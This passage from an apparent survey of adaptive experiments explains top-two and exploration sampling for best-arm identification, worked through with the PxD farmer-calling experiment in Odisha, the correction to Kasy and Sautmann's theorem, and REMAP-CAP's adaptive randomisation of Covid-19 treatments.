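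The balance comes from how the rules choose the challenger. If a rival has had more than its share of trials, the posterior gives it a much smaller chance of being best than the other rivals. It then almost never becomes the challenger until the evidence against the others is as strong. *Optimal Best Arm Identification under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the same mechanism in a proof for top-two rules that protect the privacy of the people who supply the data, and notes that the mechanism works for several ways of choosing the pair.

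### How fast the probability of a wrong winner shrinks

For normal results, a short calculation shows why equal evidence is the right target. Let the best option have a share w\* of the n trials and a rival a share w. With flat priors, the posterior for the difference between their means has a mean close to the true gap Δ and a variance of

σ²/(n w\*) + σ²/(n w) = (σ²/n)(1/w\* + 1/w).

The formula for two options gives the rival a probability Φ(−z) of being better, where z = Δ√n/(σ√(1/w\* + 1/w)). For large z, this probability shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2).

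With several rivals, the probability that the best option is not the winner is at least as large as the largest of these pairwise probabilities, and no larger than their sum. In a long experiment the largest one dominates, because the others shrink exponentially faster. The posterior probability of a wrong winner therefore shrinks like

exp(−n × min over rivals of Δ²/[2σ²(1/w\* + 1/w)]).

The number multiplying n is the exponent. If one division of trials has twice the exponent of another, it needs about half as many trials to reach the same very small probability of a wrong winner. The exponent depends only on the rival with the weakest evidence against it. Moving trials to that rival from one with stronger evidence against it therefore raises the exponent, until the evidence against both is equal.

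Consider three options, with rivals 0.1 and 0.2 below the best, and let β = 1/2. The best option's share is then 0.5, and the rivals' shares w₂ and w₃ must satisfy

0.1²/(2 + 1/w₂) = 0.2²/(2 + 1/w₃) and w₂ + w₃ = 0.5.

Solving these gives w₂ = 0.434 and w₃ = 0.066, so the best division is about 50%, 43% and 7%. The farther rival's gap is only twice as large as the closer rival's, but the closer rival gets more than six times as many trials. The exponent is 0.00116/σ², about 1.4 times the 0.00083/σ² for equal allocation.

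Suppose σ = 1 and there are 4,000 trials. If the estimated gaps match the true ones, the unequal division puts both rivals 3.05 standard errors behind the best option, and the probability of a wrong winner is about 0.2%. Equal allocation puts the closer rival 2.58 standard errors behind and the other 5.16, which raises that probability to about 0.5%, nearly all of it from the closer rival.

The advantage of top-two sampling over equal allocation grows with the number of clearly inferior options. With ten options, one rival 0.1 behind the best and eight rivals 0.5 behind, the exponent for β = 1/2 is 4.6 times that of equal allocation, and the eight inferior options together receive less than 8% of the trials. If all the rivals are equally far behind, top-two sampling with β = 1/2 has exactly the same exponent as equal allocation, because there are no weaker rivals to take trials from.

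For yes/no results, Russo's formula replaces the squared gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results produced by one success rate rule out another. For his five designs and β = 1/2, the formula gives long-run shares of about 40% for design 4, 6% for design 3, 2% for design 2 and 1% for design 1. The exponent is about 2.2 times the exponent for equal allocation, which fits the simulation well.

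### Earlier work on the ideal shares

Statisticians and engineers had found versions of these shares before Russo, from slightly different problems. In 1959 Herman Chernoff asked which experiment to do next when each trial carries a small penalty and a wrong conclusion carries a large one. In 1982 Christopher Jennison, Iain Johnstone and Bruce Turnbull minimised the expected number of trials needed for a given probability of correct selection when results are normally distributed. In 2004 Peter Glynn and Sandeep Juneja fixed the number of trials and asked which constant shares would make the chance of a mistake fall fastest as that number grew. For normally distributed results, all three problems lead to the same balance of evidence.

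If β is also free, the shares must satisfy one more condition. With equal variances, the square of the best option's share must equal the sum of the squares of the rivals' shares. In the three-option example, this gives the options about 47%, 46% and 7% of the trials, and raises the exponent by only 0.4% compared with β = 1/2.

In 2000, Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues published a simpler approximation for simulation studies, called optimal computing budget allocation. It makes each rival's share of trials inversely proportional to the square of its gap from the best option, as if the best option's mean were known exactly. In the example, the shares are about 45%, 44% and 11%, and the exponent is about 5% below the best possible. The approximation improves as the number of options grows.

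All these shares depend on the true gaps, which the experiment is meant to discover. The usual solution is to apply the formula to gaps estimated from the results so far. Chernoff complained in 1975 that this treats an estimate from a few observations as if it were as reliable as one from many. An option that has bad luck early can look clearly inferior, and the formula then assigns it few of the trials that could correct the estimate. A posterior accounts for the uncertainty about such an option, so the top-two rules are more likely to try it again.

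Russo also compared top-two Thompson sampling with rules that had an unfair advantage, because they used the true means to keep as closely as possible to the ideal shares. In 14 settings with 5 to 15 options, both the exact shares and the computing-budget shares needed at least 19% more trials than top-two Thompson sampling with β = 1/2 to reach 0.99. In their worst settings, the exact shares needed more than twice as many trials and the computing-budget shares more than three times as many.

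Russo suggests two reasons. The formulas for the ideal shares are approximations that become accurate only in long experiments, and fixed shares can't respond to surprising results. If a rival's first few trials happen to go very badly, top-two sampling can stop trying it early, while a rule with fixed shares continues as planned. Russo doesn't formally explain the result, but it is a good reason not to assume that the "optimal" shares are optimal in an experiment of ordinary length.

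### How much the choice of β matters

Russo proved that, for any number of options, the exponent with β = 1/2 is at least half the best exponent that any rule can achieve, including rules that adapt to the results. This holds because rescaling the ideal shares to give the best option half of the trials, and the rivals together the other half, leaves every option with at least half of its ideal share. The evidence against each rival therefore builds up at least half as fast. Top-two sampling does at least as well as this rescaled division because it divides the rivals' half in the best way.

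The loss is usually much smaller than a factor of two. In Russo's 14 settings, the best exponent was between 1.00 and 1.34 times the exponent for β = 1/2. The larger ratios came from settings with many equally poor rivals. With nine such rivals and normally distributed results, the best option should get only a quarter of the trials, since each rival must also be tried enough to compare it with the best. In the simulations, using the ideal β saved at most 15% of the trials, and in most settings it saved none.

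The theorem requires that the means all differ, that the results follow one of a family of standard distributions, that the possible parameter values lie in a bounded range, and that the prior density stay above some positive level throughout that range. These conditions exclude normal priors, and even the flat priors on success rates that Russo used for his five designs. Shang, de Heide and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Confidence Guarantees for Bayesian Best-Arm Identification*, filled this gap for top-two Thompson sampling, with proofs for normal and yes/no results, both with flat priors. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (2022) extended related guarantees to any results that lie within known bounds, but noted that the theory still described only the limit of very long experiments.

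Russo could make β approach its ideal value by repeatedly solving for the ideal shares, but he found the method inelegant and asked for a simpler one. Qin and You (2023), in *Dual-Directed Algorithm Design for Efficient Pure Exploration*, supplied it. Their rule, information-directed selection, uses a different coin for each pair. If the apparent best option has had n₁ trials and the challenger n₂, and their variances are equal, the rule tries the apparent best with probability

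n₂/(n₁ + n₂).

It thus favours whichever of the two has had fewer trials, because that option's mean is more uncertain. In the three-option example, suppose the options have had 469, 464 and 67 trials. When the closer rival is the challenger, the two are almost equally likely to get the trial. When the more distant rival is the challenger, the apparent best gets the trial only 12% of the time. Over many trials, this rule produces the ideal share of 47% without anyone calculating it. Qin and You proved that top-two Thompson sampling with this rule achieves the best possible exponent for normal results when all the means differ.

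Russo conjectured that a similar rule for finding the best several options would come within a factor of two of the best exponent. *A Simple and General Approach to top-k Selection* (2026) proves a guarantee of this size for a rule that chooses the best k options, with mistakes measured by expected loss. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the approach to a series of decisions in which each choice affects the next situation, using posterior draws to find the best plan.

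### When to stop

The rules so far determine which option to try next, but the experimenter also needs a rule for when to stop. A natural one is to stop when some option's probability of being best exceeds 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of error. Russo asked whether an experimenter who follows this rule would choose wrongly in at most about a fraction δ of experiments, whatever the options' true means are.

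Shang and colleagues proved such a guarantee, but only for a much stricter threshold. With five options and δ = 0.01, the experimenter may stop after 1,000 trials only if the probability of a wrong winner is below one in 50 billion. Every rival must then be more than six and a half standard errors behind the apparent best, whereas a single comparison planned in advance would need fewer than three. The threshold is this strict because it must work for every possible set of means and allow the experimenter to check the results after each trial. The proof also relies on inequalities that are probably looser than necessary.

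As δ becomes very small, the extra strictness matters less. Shang and colleagues showed that for normal results with different means, the expected number of trials approaches ln(1/δ) divided by the exponent for the chosen β. In this limit, no rule that gives the best option the same share of trials can need fewer on average. At an ordinary error rate such as 1%, most of the trials come from terms that are negligible in the limit.

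They also sped up top-two Thompson sampling, which can take many draws to find a challenger. Once an option has a 0.999 probability of being best, another option comes out highest in only about one draw in 1,000. Their shortcut uses a single draw to choose the first option, then takes as challenger the rival whose estimated gap from the first is smallest relative to the gap's standard error. In one of their tests, the shortcut was about 14 times faster per trial than the original and needed about as many trials.

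Cho and Kallus (2026), in *Exploration in the Limit*, reduce the strictness by requiring the error rate to be only approximately right. They set a minimum length for the experiment, and the approximation improves as this minimum grows. The results can then follow almost any bounded distribution, and the experimenter can use information about individual participants to reduce the noise. In their simulations, this cut the average number of trials by up to 33% while keeping the error rate within its limit. The approach seems suitable for a website test with many thousands of visitors, but not for a trial with forty patients.

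The top-two rules have weaker support when the number of trials is fixed. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) tested two of them in experiments of increasing length. With these two rules, the share of experiments that ended with the wrong option fell more slowly than exponentially, while with several rules better suited to a fixed number of trials it fell exponentially. This doesn't contradict Russo's theorem, which describes how the posterior behaves in any one experiment that continues indefinitely. The share of wrong choices at a fixed length also depends on rare experiments in which the best option starts badly and has too little time to recover.

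### Counting the losses during the experiment

Russo's exponent gives every trial equal weight, but a poor treatment is worse for the participant than a good one. Qin and Russo account for this difference. In their model, an experimenter treats people from a population of n one at a time, can stop at any point, and then gives everyone left the same option. Total regret is the in-trial regret plus the final regret of everyone who receives the adopted option. Each trial also carries a penalty c, which represents the wish to finish soon.

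Qin and Russo found that these costs affect the best long-run division of trials only by changing the best option's share. Once that share is set, the experimenter should still divide the remaining trials among the rivals so that the evidence against each is equal. If c is very large, the best option's share is the one that makes the experiment shortest. As c approaches zero, the share approaches one, and the rule behaves like Thompson sampling. Adjusting β, the best option's share, is therefore enough to cover the whole range between a quick experiment and one with low regret.

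The table shows the results of their formulas for the three-option example with gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, when the population is very large. A value of 1 is the best any rule can achieve on that measure.

| Share of trials given to the best option, β | Length of the experiment | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| 0.7 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.07 |
| 0.99 | 29 | 1.01 |

Reducing β from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the experiment to about a ninth of its length and raises total regret by only 6%. A fair coin almost minimises the length but leaves total regret 62% above its minimum. Qin and Russo proved that, for any set of different means, a fair coin keeps both the length and total regret to at most twice their minimums.

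Top-two sampling keeps giving half of its trials to inferior options, but its regret is still fairly low because the experiment soon ends. The length of the experiment grows only with the logarithm of the population, so the regret during it does too. The stopping rule limits the probability of adopting the wrong option to about 1/n, so the expected loss afterwards, summed over the whole population, remains small. Thompson sampling instead keeps regret low by making trials of inferior options increasingly rare.

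The two aims still differ. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) describes a result from the same year on minimising the in-trial regret incurred before the experimenter can name the best option with a given confidence. The rule with the lowest regret is not the one that needs the fewest trials. An experimenter concerned mainly about time should therefore choose a lower β than one concerned mainly about the participants.

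Qin and Russo warn that their theory suits only large populations, where the benefit of adopting a better option far outweighs the cost of finding it. When trials are expensive, few people remain to benefit, or the options are almost equally good, it may be better to adopt a probably inferior option quickly than to keep testing until the best one is identified.

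## Calling farmers in India: an experiment guided by the probability of being best

In June 2019 the non-profit Precision Agriculture for Development (now PxD) wanted to find the best way to phone rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha. It ran a free advice service there with the state government and used automated calls to enrol farmers. Kasy and Sautmann (2021) designed an experiment to help it choose, which they describe in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*. Unlike Russo's simulated designs, the calls had unknown success rates, and the results arrived in batches.

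PxD compared six types of call, combining two call times (10 am or 6:30 pm) with three text message options (an hour ahead, 24 hours ahead, or none). A call succeeded if the farmer answered all five enrolment questions. PxD set aside 10,000 valid phone numbers and called them in 17 waves, nearly all of which had 600 numbers. Each wave took two days, because some text messages had to go out the day before the call.

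Kasy and Sautmann (2019), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment for Policy Choice*, registered the plan the day before the first wave. The success rate of each type of call started with an independent flat prior, so each type got about 100 phone numbers in the first wave. After every wave, PxD entered the results into an app, which updated the posteriors and calculated how many phone numbers each type should get next.

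### Dividing up a wave

In principle, a computer could find the best possible plan by working backwards from the last wave, but it would have to compute the best action for every record the experiment might produce. A record consists of six call counts and six success counts. Since the total number of calls is known, eleven of these twelve numbers can vary freely, so the number of possible records grows roughly as the eleventh power of the number of calls. Doubling the number of calls would multiply the number of possible records by about 2,000.

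Kasy and Sautmann instead used a simple rule, exploration sampling. If p is an option's probability of being best, its share of the next wave is

p(1 − p) / (sum of p(1 − p) over all the options).

Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being best. Multiplying each probability by one minus itself gives 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, so the options receive 44%, 39% and 17% of the trials. Compared with Thompson sampling, the rule assigns fewer trials to the leading option and more to its rivals.

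The formula comes from a small change to Thompson sampling. Suppose we assign the farmers in a wave one at a time, with the same probabilities throughout, and redraw whenever a draw repeats the previous farmer's type of call. After option A, the next farmer gets option B with probability p_B/(1 − p_A). If A's share is proportional to p_A(1 − p_A), and likewise for the other options, then switches from A to B and from B to A both happen at a rate proportional to p_A × p_B, so the shares stay constant.

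This rule never assigns the same option to two farmers in a row, so no option can get more than half of a wave. With only two options, each gets exactly half, whatever the results so far. The rule can therefore improve on equal allocation only with three or more options.

Running an experiment in waves creates a difficulty for rules that choose one trial at a time. After a very large first wave, the posterior usually gives one option nearly all the probability of being best. Thompson sampling would then give that option nearly the whole second wave, while exploration sampling would split the wave about equally between the two best options. Russo's top-two probability sampling would also use two options, but it does this even after a small first wave, when a third or fourth option may still have a good chance of being best. Exploration sampling keeps several options in the experiment until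 the evidence separates them, and it has no share β to set in advance.

PxD's app also matched the number of calls for each option to its share, apart from rounding. If an option's share was 20%, it got 120 of the 600 calls, whereas choosing an option at random for each call might easily have given it 105 or 135.

### What PxD found

In every wave after the first, the experiment assigned the most phone numbers to the 10 am call with a text message an hour before. The next-best options also got large shares, especially early on. The final results were as follows.

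| Time of call | Text message | Calls | Successes | Success rate | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am | None | 903 | 145 | 16.1% | 0.009 |
| 10 am | 1 hour ahead | 3,931 | 757 | 19.3% | 0.754 |
| 10 am | 24 hours ahead | 2,234 | 400 | 17.9% | 0.073 |
| 6:30 pm | None | 366 | 53 | 14.5% | 0.011 |
| 6:30 pm | 1 hour ahead | 1,081 | 182 | 16.8% | 0.027 |
| 6:30 pm | 24 hours ahead | 1,485 | 267 | 18.0% | 0.126 |

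The evening call without a text message had the lowest success rate. Its probability of being best was still slightly higher than that of the morning call without a text message, because it had only 366 calls and its true success rate is therefore less certain.

Of all the calls, 18.04% succeeded. Kasy and Sautmann estimate that equal assignment would have given 17.15%, the average of the six posterior means. That is a gain of about 89 enrolments per 10,000 calls. It came from giving more calls to the types that worked better, although exploration sampling is designed to improve the choice made after the experiment rather than the success rate during it.

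If PxD had made 1,667 calls of each type and seen the same success rates, the evening call without a text message would have ended 3.5 standard errors behind the leader. It actually ended 2.4 behind, because it got so few calls. The calls it didn't get went to harder comparisons, which improved modestly. The morning call with a text message 24 hours ahead ended 1.3 standard errors behind, compared with 1.0 with equal numbers of calls, and the evening call with the same message ended 1.06 behind, compared with 0.93. The evidence against the five rivals was still far from equal after 17 waves.

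The calculations assume that each type's true success rate stayed the same throughout the experiment. The shares changed from wave to wave, so if farmers had become easier to reach over the weeks, a type with many late calls would look better than it was.

### Acting on a probability of 0.754

The leading type of call has a 0.754 probability of being best, so there is about a one-in-four chance that another type is better. PxD's *Adaptive Treatment Assignment of Outreach Enrollment Calls* therefore overstates the result when it describes it as strong evidence about which type was best. The evidence that the leading type is a good choice is much stronger than the evidence that it is the best one.

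The expected losses in the table show why. They come from applying the formula for two options to the leader and each rival in turn, treating the posteriors from the counts above as normal. The advantage, its standard deviation and the loss are in percentage points.

| Rival | Leader's advantage | Standard deviation | Probability that the rival is better | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:30 pm, 24 hours ahead | 1.25 | 1.18 | 14% | 0.087 |
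| 10 am, 24 hours ahead | 1.34 | 1.03 | 10% | 0.046 |
| 6:30 pm, 1 hour ahead | 2.38 | 1.30 | 3% | 0.017 |
| 10 am, none | 3.14 | 1.37 | 1% | 0.005 |
| 6:30 pm, none | 4.60 | 1.95 | 1% | 0.006 |

The five losses add up to about 0.16 percentage points, or 0.14 if computed from the rounded means and standard deviations that Kasy and Sautmann published. The expected loss from adopting the leader is at most this sum. If only one rival is better than the leader, the true loss is that rival's advantage, which is also what the sum includes. If several are better, the sum includes all their advantages, although the true loss is only the largest. The expected loss is at least 0.087 points, the largest of the five losses.

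For every 1,000 farmers it calls, PxD can expect about 193 enrolments if it adopts the leader, at most 1.6 fewer than with the best type. If another type is better, the leader's enrolment rate is lower by at most about two-thirds of a percentage point on average. Adopting the evening call with a message 24 hours ahead would give a rate about 1.25 percentage points lower than the leader's, on average. If the six types cost the same to run, PxD should adopt the leader, which here has both the highest posterior mean and the highest probability of being best.

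If the true gaps are as large as the estimated ones, reaching a probability of 0.95 would take roughly 30,000 calls, split among the treatments in the same proportions. That is three times as many as PxD made. The registration set no threshold for this probability. It fixed the number of calls in advance and left out the usual minimum detectable effect, on the grounds that treatments "are evaluated based on expected regret".

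By the same calculation, if PxD had split the calls equally rather than adapting the experiment, the five losses would have added up to about 0.27 points instead of 0.16, assuming the same success rates.

The flat priors matter less here than they did with MacAlister's 24 patients. Six versions of the same phone call probably have similar success rates, so a more realistic prior might centre each rate on 17.5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With that prior, the two versions closest to the leader are 1.1 and 1.3 standard deviations behind it, almost the same as with the flat priors. The more realistic prior pulls the estimates together, but it also makes them less uncertain, and the two effects nearly cancel.

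### Simulations based on three earlier experiments

A single experiment can't show how often exploration sampling leads to a good choice, so Kasy and Sautmann simulated it 100,000 times for each of three published experiments in development economics. They treated each experiment's average results as the true success rates and kept its original sample size. The experiments were on the price of a household product in Zambia (about 1,000 participants), seasonal migration in Bangladesh (about 1,900), and subsidies for malaria treatment (about 2,200).

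The table shows the average results with ten waves, with both kinds of regret in percentage points.

| Experiment | Rule | Final regret | Best option adopted | In-trial regret per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | Exploration sampling | 0.08 | 98.9% | 7.0 |
| | Thompson sampling | 0.13 | 98.2% | 4.2 |
| | Equal allocation | 0.51 | 93.3% | 17.8 |
| Bangladesh | Exploration sampling | 0.39 | 82.0% | 2.5 |
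| | Thompson sampling | 0.43 | 80.1% | 2.1 |
| | Equal allocation | 0.54 | 74.9% | 12.0 |
| Malaria | Exploration sampling | 0.60 | 59.2% | 3.1 |
| | Thompson sampling | 0.61 | 58.9% | 2.8 |
| | Equal allocation | 0.85 | 52.9% | 7.4 |

The gain was largest in the Zambian case, where the success rates were widely and evenly spaced. Early waves were enough to identify the weak options, so later waves could concentrate on the strong ones. In the Bangladeshi case, two of the four options were clearly better than the others but very close to each other. Exploration sampling soon discarded the weak pair, but telling the remaining two apart took more people than the experiment had. Choosing the worse of those two also lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points, so final regret fell by just 0.15 points.

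In the malaria simulations, the best option was selected in only 59% of runs, even with exploration sampling. But the selected option was only 0.6 points worse than the best on average, because several of the leading options were nearly as good.

Most of the gain came from adapting the allocation just once. In the Zambian case, equal allocation had a final regret of 0.51 points. Two waves of exploration sampling cut this to 0.17, four waves to 0.10 and ten waves to 0.08. An organisation that can look at its results only once, halfway through, can therefore benefit a good deal.

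Thompson sampling did nearly as well as exploration sampling on final regret, and better on in-trial regret. The slow rate that Bubeck and colleagues proved for such rules applies to long experiments, but the experiments here had at most about 2,200 participants. Someone who cared about the participants as well as the final choice could reasonably have preferred Thompson sampling in all three cases.

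The simulations probably make the adaptive rules look slightly better than they are. Chance contributes to the differences between observed averages, so the true rates in the original experiments are probably closer together than the simulated ones.

Other researchers now use exploration sampling as a benchmark. *Active Inference with People* (2026) compares it with Thompson sampling, a fixed design and a new method that accounts for each participant's level of education. The adaptive methods did better than the fixed design, and the new method sometimes did better than the other two adaptive methods. Kasy and Sautmann's basic version of exploration sampling ignores such information, but they also suggest a version that calculates separate probabilities for each group of people.

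### The error in the original theorem

Kasy and Sautmann also gave a theoretical argument for their rule. In Theorem 1, they stated that as the number of waves grows, half of all trials go to the best option, and the other half are divided among the other options so that the evidence against each becomes equally strong. They also stated that final regret, averaged over many repetitions of the experiment with the same true success rates, shrinks exponentially, and that no rule giving half its trials to the best option can make it shrink faster.

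In September 2021 Kaito Ariu and three colleagues showed that the claim about final regret is false. They also found faults in the arguments for the other two claims and repaired them. Two months later, Kasy and Sautmann (2021) accepted the criticism and published a new version of the theorem in *Correction regarding "Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice"*.

The corrected theorem gives exploration sampling the same guarantee as top-two sampling with β = 1/2. This guarantee is about how fast the posterior probability of a wrong winner shrinks within one long experiment. The false claim was about how often the experimenter adopts the wrong option when the whole experiment is repeated. The two need not shrink at the same rate, because a few very bad runs can account for nearly all the wrong choices.

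The correction gives a simple example, using an artificial rule rather than exploration sampling. Before an experiment of T waves, the experimenter makes a random draw, independent of the options. With probability 1/T, every trial goes to the worst option; otherwise, the trials follow the ideal shares. Suppose the best option succeeds 80% of the time and the worst 60%, with flat priors. If every trial goes to the worst option, its posterior mean ends up at about 60%, while the others stay at 50%. The experimenter then adopts the worst option because it has the highest posterior mean.

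Now suppose that ordinary runs end with the wrong option with probability exp(−0.05T). After 100 waves this is 0.7%, about the same as the 1% of runs that are bad. After 500 waves it is about one in 70 billion, but one run in 500 is still bad. Practically all the wrong choices now come from bad runs, whose frequency falls only as 1/T. In a typical run, the posterior would still converge exponentially, as the corrected theorem says.

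In a bad run, the posterior would correctly show that the experimenter knew nothing about the untried options and that one of them was probably better, but no trials would be left to test them. With a real adaptive rule, a bad run can come from early bad luck for the best option, as with the top-two rules.

Kasy and Sautmann traced their mistake to applying a result by Glynn and Juneja about experiments with fixed shares to shares that depend on earlier outcomes. In an adaptive experiment, the shares must approach the right values with high probability, and the chance that they are badly wrong must also shrink exponentially. Their original proof didn't ensure the second condition.

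A smaller problem would remain even with fixed shares. For yes/no results, the posterior probability of a wrong winner and the frequency of wrong choices have slightly different exponents, about 0.102 and 0.112 for two options with equal shares and success rates of 90% and 50%. The exponents are identical for normal results with a known variance, and the difference is negligible for success rates as close as those of the Odisha calls.

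### How rare can wrong choices become?

Ariu and colleagues based their counterexample on a lower limit that applies to every possible rule. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, measure the difficulty of a problem by

H = sum of 1/gap² over the inferior options,

where an option's gap is the distance of its mean from the best one. Many researchers had expected that a good rule could bring the probability of a wrong choice down to about exp(−T/H) after T trials, apart from constants. Carpentier and Locatelli proved that this is impossible for a rule that doesn't know H in advance. With K options, every such rule faces at least one problem where the probability is no smaller than about exp(−T/(H log K)), again apart from constants.

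The proof uses K similar problems, with a different option best in each. With a fixed number of trials, even an experimenter who knows that the true problem is one of these K cannot collect enough evidence about every option, so the rule makes too many mistakes in at least one problem. An experimenter who can continue until the evidence is strong enough avoids these extra mistakes, because a harder problem only makes the experiment longer.

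Under the original Theorem 1, the rate doesn't get worse in this way as the number of options grows, so the theorem conflicts with Carpentier and Locatelli's limit when log K is large enough. But their limit contains a constant of 400, which log K has to offset. Kasy and Sautmann note in a footnote that the counterexample therefore needs more than exp(800) options, or about 10 to the power 347. They presume that examples with fewer options exist.

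None of these rates matters much for the Odisha experiment, because there were too few calls for theorems about very small error probabilities to be informative. With the estimated gaps, H is about 15,000, which is more than the number of calls, so even exp(−T/H) would be about one half.

The error does not affect the practical results. The 0.754 and the expected loss of at most 0.16 points come from the Odisha posterior, which depends only on the calls that PxD made. The simulations measured final regret directly over 100,000 repetitions, including any bad runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents exploration sampling as a method for choosing policies, but it replaces the false claim with the correction's new limit on expected loss.

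That limit caps the expected loss of the adopted option at one minus the posterior probability of the truly best option. This holds because success rates lie between 0 and 1, so a wrong choice loses at most 1. The option most likely to be best therefore has an expected loss no larger than the probability that it is not the best, and the option with the highest posterior mean does at least as well. But the limit is very loose. If the leading call in Odisha is truly the best, the limit allows an expected loss of up to 24.6 percentage points, about 150 times the figure calculated from the pairwise comparisons.

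An experimenter who wants a guarantee about repeated experiments can use a simpler design. In *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials*, Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025) studied designs that test all the options equally, drop the worst at a planned point and divide the remaining trials among the rest. For three or more options with normal results of equal variance and a single best option, they proved that some of these designs make final regret shrink at a faster exponential rate than equal allocation does, whatever the true means. With six options, dropping the worst after slightly more than 60% of the trials is enough. PxD would have made a little over 6,000 calls before dropping an option, and would have changed nothing after that.

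Imbens and colleagues tried such a design in simulations based on a fundraising experiment with four options, in which only about 2% of people gave. It did about as well as equal allocation in small samples and better in large ones, even though donations are far from normally distributed. The guarantee again applies to long experiments, and it is only that the design will improve on equal allocation. In general, no design can be the best for every set of true means when the number of trials is fixed.

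## Patients in adaptive trials: changing the chances of assignment as evidence arrives

Kasy and Sautmann could treat the Odisha success rates as constant, and a farmer who missed a call lost little. In an intensive care unit, a patient can die from a bad assignment, which makes adaptive assignment more attractive to doctors. But it is also harder to trust there, because patients and standard care can change within weeks.

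The main example is REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia. It has recruited more than 13,000 patients since 2016, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*. It is a "platform" trial, meaning it keeps running while treatments enter and leave it. REMAP-CAP groups competing treatments into domains, such as antivirals or steroids, and randomly assigns each patient one treatment from every domain they are eligible for. In many domains, one of the options is no treatment, which serves as the control.

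### From probabilities to chances of assignment

REMAP-CAP's *Statistical Analysis Appendix* (2019) gives the assignment rule as it stood shortly before the pandemic. About once a month, the trial's statisticians update the posterior and estimate each treatment's probability of being best, p, from at least 100,000 draws. If n patients have already had a treatment, its chance of assignment is proportional to

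√(p/(n + 1)).

Suppose three treatments have probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and have had 199, 49 and 99 patients. The square roots are 0.057, 0.080 and 0.020. Dividing each by their sum gives chances of 36%, 51% and 13%, where Thompson sampling would give 64%, 32% and 4%. The second treatment gets the most patients although it is only half as likely as the first to be best, because it has had far fewer patients so far. No treatment's chance may fall below 10%, and a new treatment gets an equal share until 25 patients have received it. (The real calculation covers combinations of treatments from all the domains, and runs separately for different groups of patients.)

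The square root is a case of a more general rule that Thall and Wathen proposed in *Practical Bayesian Adaptive Randomisation in Clinical Trials* (2007). The rule takes the probabilities that treatments A and B are better, P and Q, raises both to a power c and rescales them, so that A's chance of assignment is

P^c / (P^c + Q^c).

Setting c = 1 gives Thompson sampling, and c = 0 gives equal assignment. Thall and Wathen suggested c = n/(2N), where n is the number of patients so far and N is the planned maximum. The power then rises from 0 at the start to 1/2 at the end, so early results have little influence.

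For example, in a trial with a maximum of 200 patients, 8 of the first 20 patients on a new treatment might respond, compared with 5 of the first 20 on the control. With flat priors, the probability that the new treatment is better is 0.84. After these 40 patients, the exponent is 40/(2 × 200) = 0.1. Since 0.84^0.1 = 0.983 and 0.16^0.1 = 0.833, the next patient gets the new treatment with probability 0.983/1.816, or 54%. Under Thompson sampling, that probability would be 84%. If the probability of superiority were still 0.84 after 160 patients, the exponent would be 0.4 and the next patient would have a 66% chance of getting the new treatment.

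### Tocilizumab and sarilumab

In 2020 REMAP-CAP began testing drugs that dampen the immune system in patients critically ill with Covid-19. Two, tocilizumab and sarilumab, block the receptor for interleukin-6, a protein that drives inflammation. Gordon, Mouncey and colleagues compared these drugs with control in *Interleukin-6 Receptor Antagonists in Critically Ill Patients with Covid-19* (2021).

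The outcome was a scale. A patient who died in hospital scored −1, and a survivor scored the number of days, up to 21, without support for the lungs or circulation. The model summarises each treatment by an odds ratio against control. An odds ratio of 1.5 means that the treatment multiplies the odds of scoring above any given point on the scale by 1.5, and this includes the odds of surviving at all. The priors for the treatment effects were neutral, and the trial had no maximum size. It continued until a posterior probability crossed one of these thresholds:

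| Conclusion | Posterior probability required |
|---|---|
| Better than all the others | More than 99% that the treatment is best |
| Inferior | Less than 0.25% that the treatment is best |
| Effective | More than 99% that its odds ratio against control exceeds 1 |
| Futile | Less than 5% that its odds ratio against control exceeds 1.2 |
| Two treatments equivalent | More than 90% that the odds ratio between them lies between 0.83 and 1.2 |

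An interim analysis as of October 28, 2020 found a 99.75% probability that tocilizumab was better than control, with an odds ratio of 1.87. REMAP-CAP closed the control group on November 19 and continued comparing the active drugs until April 2021. Derde, Gordon and colleagues (2025) reported the final results in *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19*, including those for anakinra, which blocks a different inflammatory signal from tocilizumab.

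| Treatment | Patients analysed | Died in hospital | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Probability of superiority to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To November 2020* | | | | |
| Tocilizumab | 350 | 28% | 1.64 (1.25–2.14) | over 99.9% |
| Sarilumab | 45 | 22% | 1.76 (1.17–2.91) | 99.5% |
| Control | 397 | 36% | | |
| *To April 2021* | | | | |
| Tocilizumab | 943 | 34% | 1.46 (1.13–1.87) | 99.8% |
| Sarilumab | 483 | 33% | 1.50 (1.13–2.00) | 99.8% |
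| Anakinra | 365 | 40% | 0.99 (0.74–1.35) | 46.6% |
| Control | 406 | 37% | | |

The estimate for tocilizumab fell from 1.87 to 1.64 and then to 1.46. Some shrinkage is expected, because a trial that acts when a probability crosses a threshold tends to do so when chance has favoured the treatment. The conclusion did not change, but the estimated benefit at the time of the decision was probably too high.

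The 99.5% probability for sarilumab looks surprising for 45 patients. Ten of them died, compared with 19 of the 63 controls enrolled while sarilumab was an option. On those counts alone, with flat priors, the probability that sarilumab lowers the death rate would be only about 0.81. Some of the difference comes from the fuller outcome scale and from adjustments for age, sex, place and time. But the model also included the assumption that two drugs acting on the same receptor probably have similar effects, which pulled each estimate towards their shared average. Much of the evidence for sarilumab therefore came from patients given tocilizumab. The assumption was reasonable, and results from the next 438 patients supported it.

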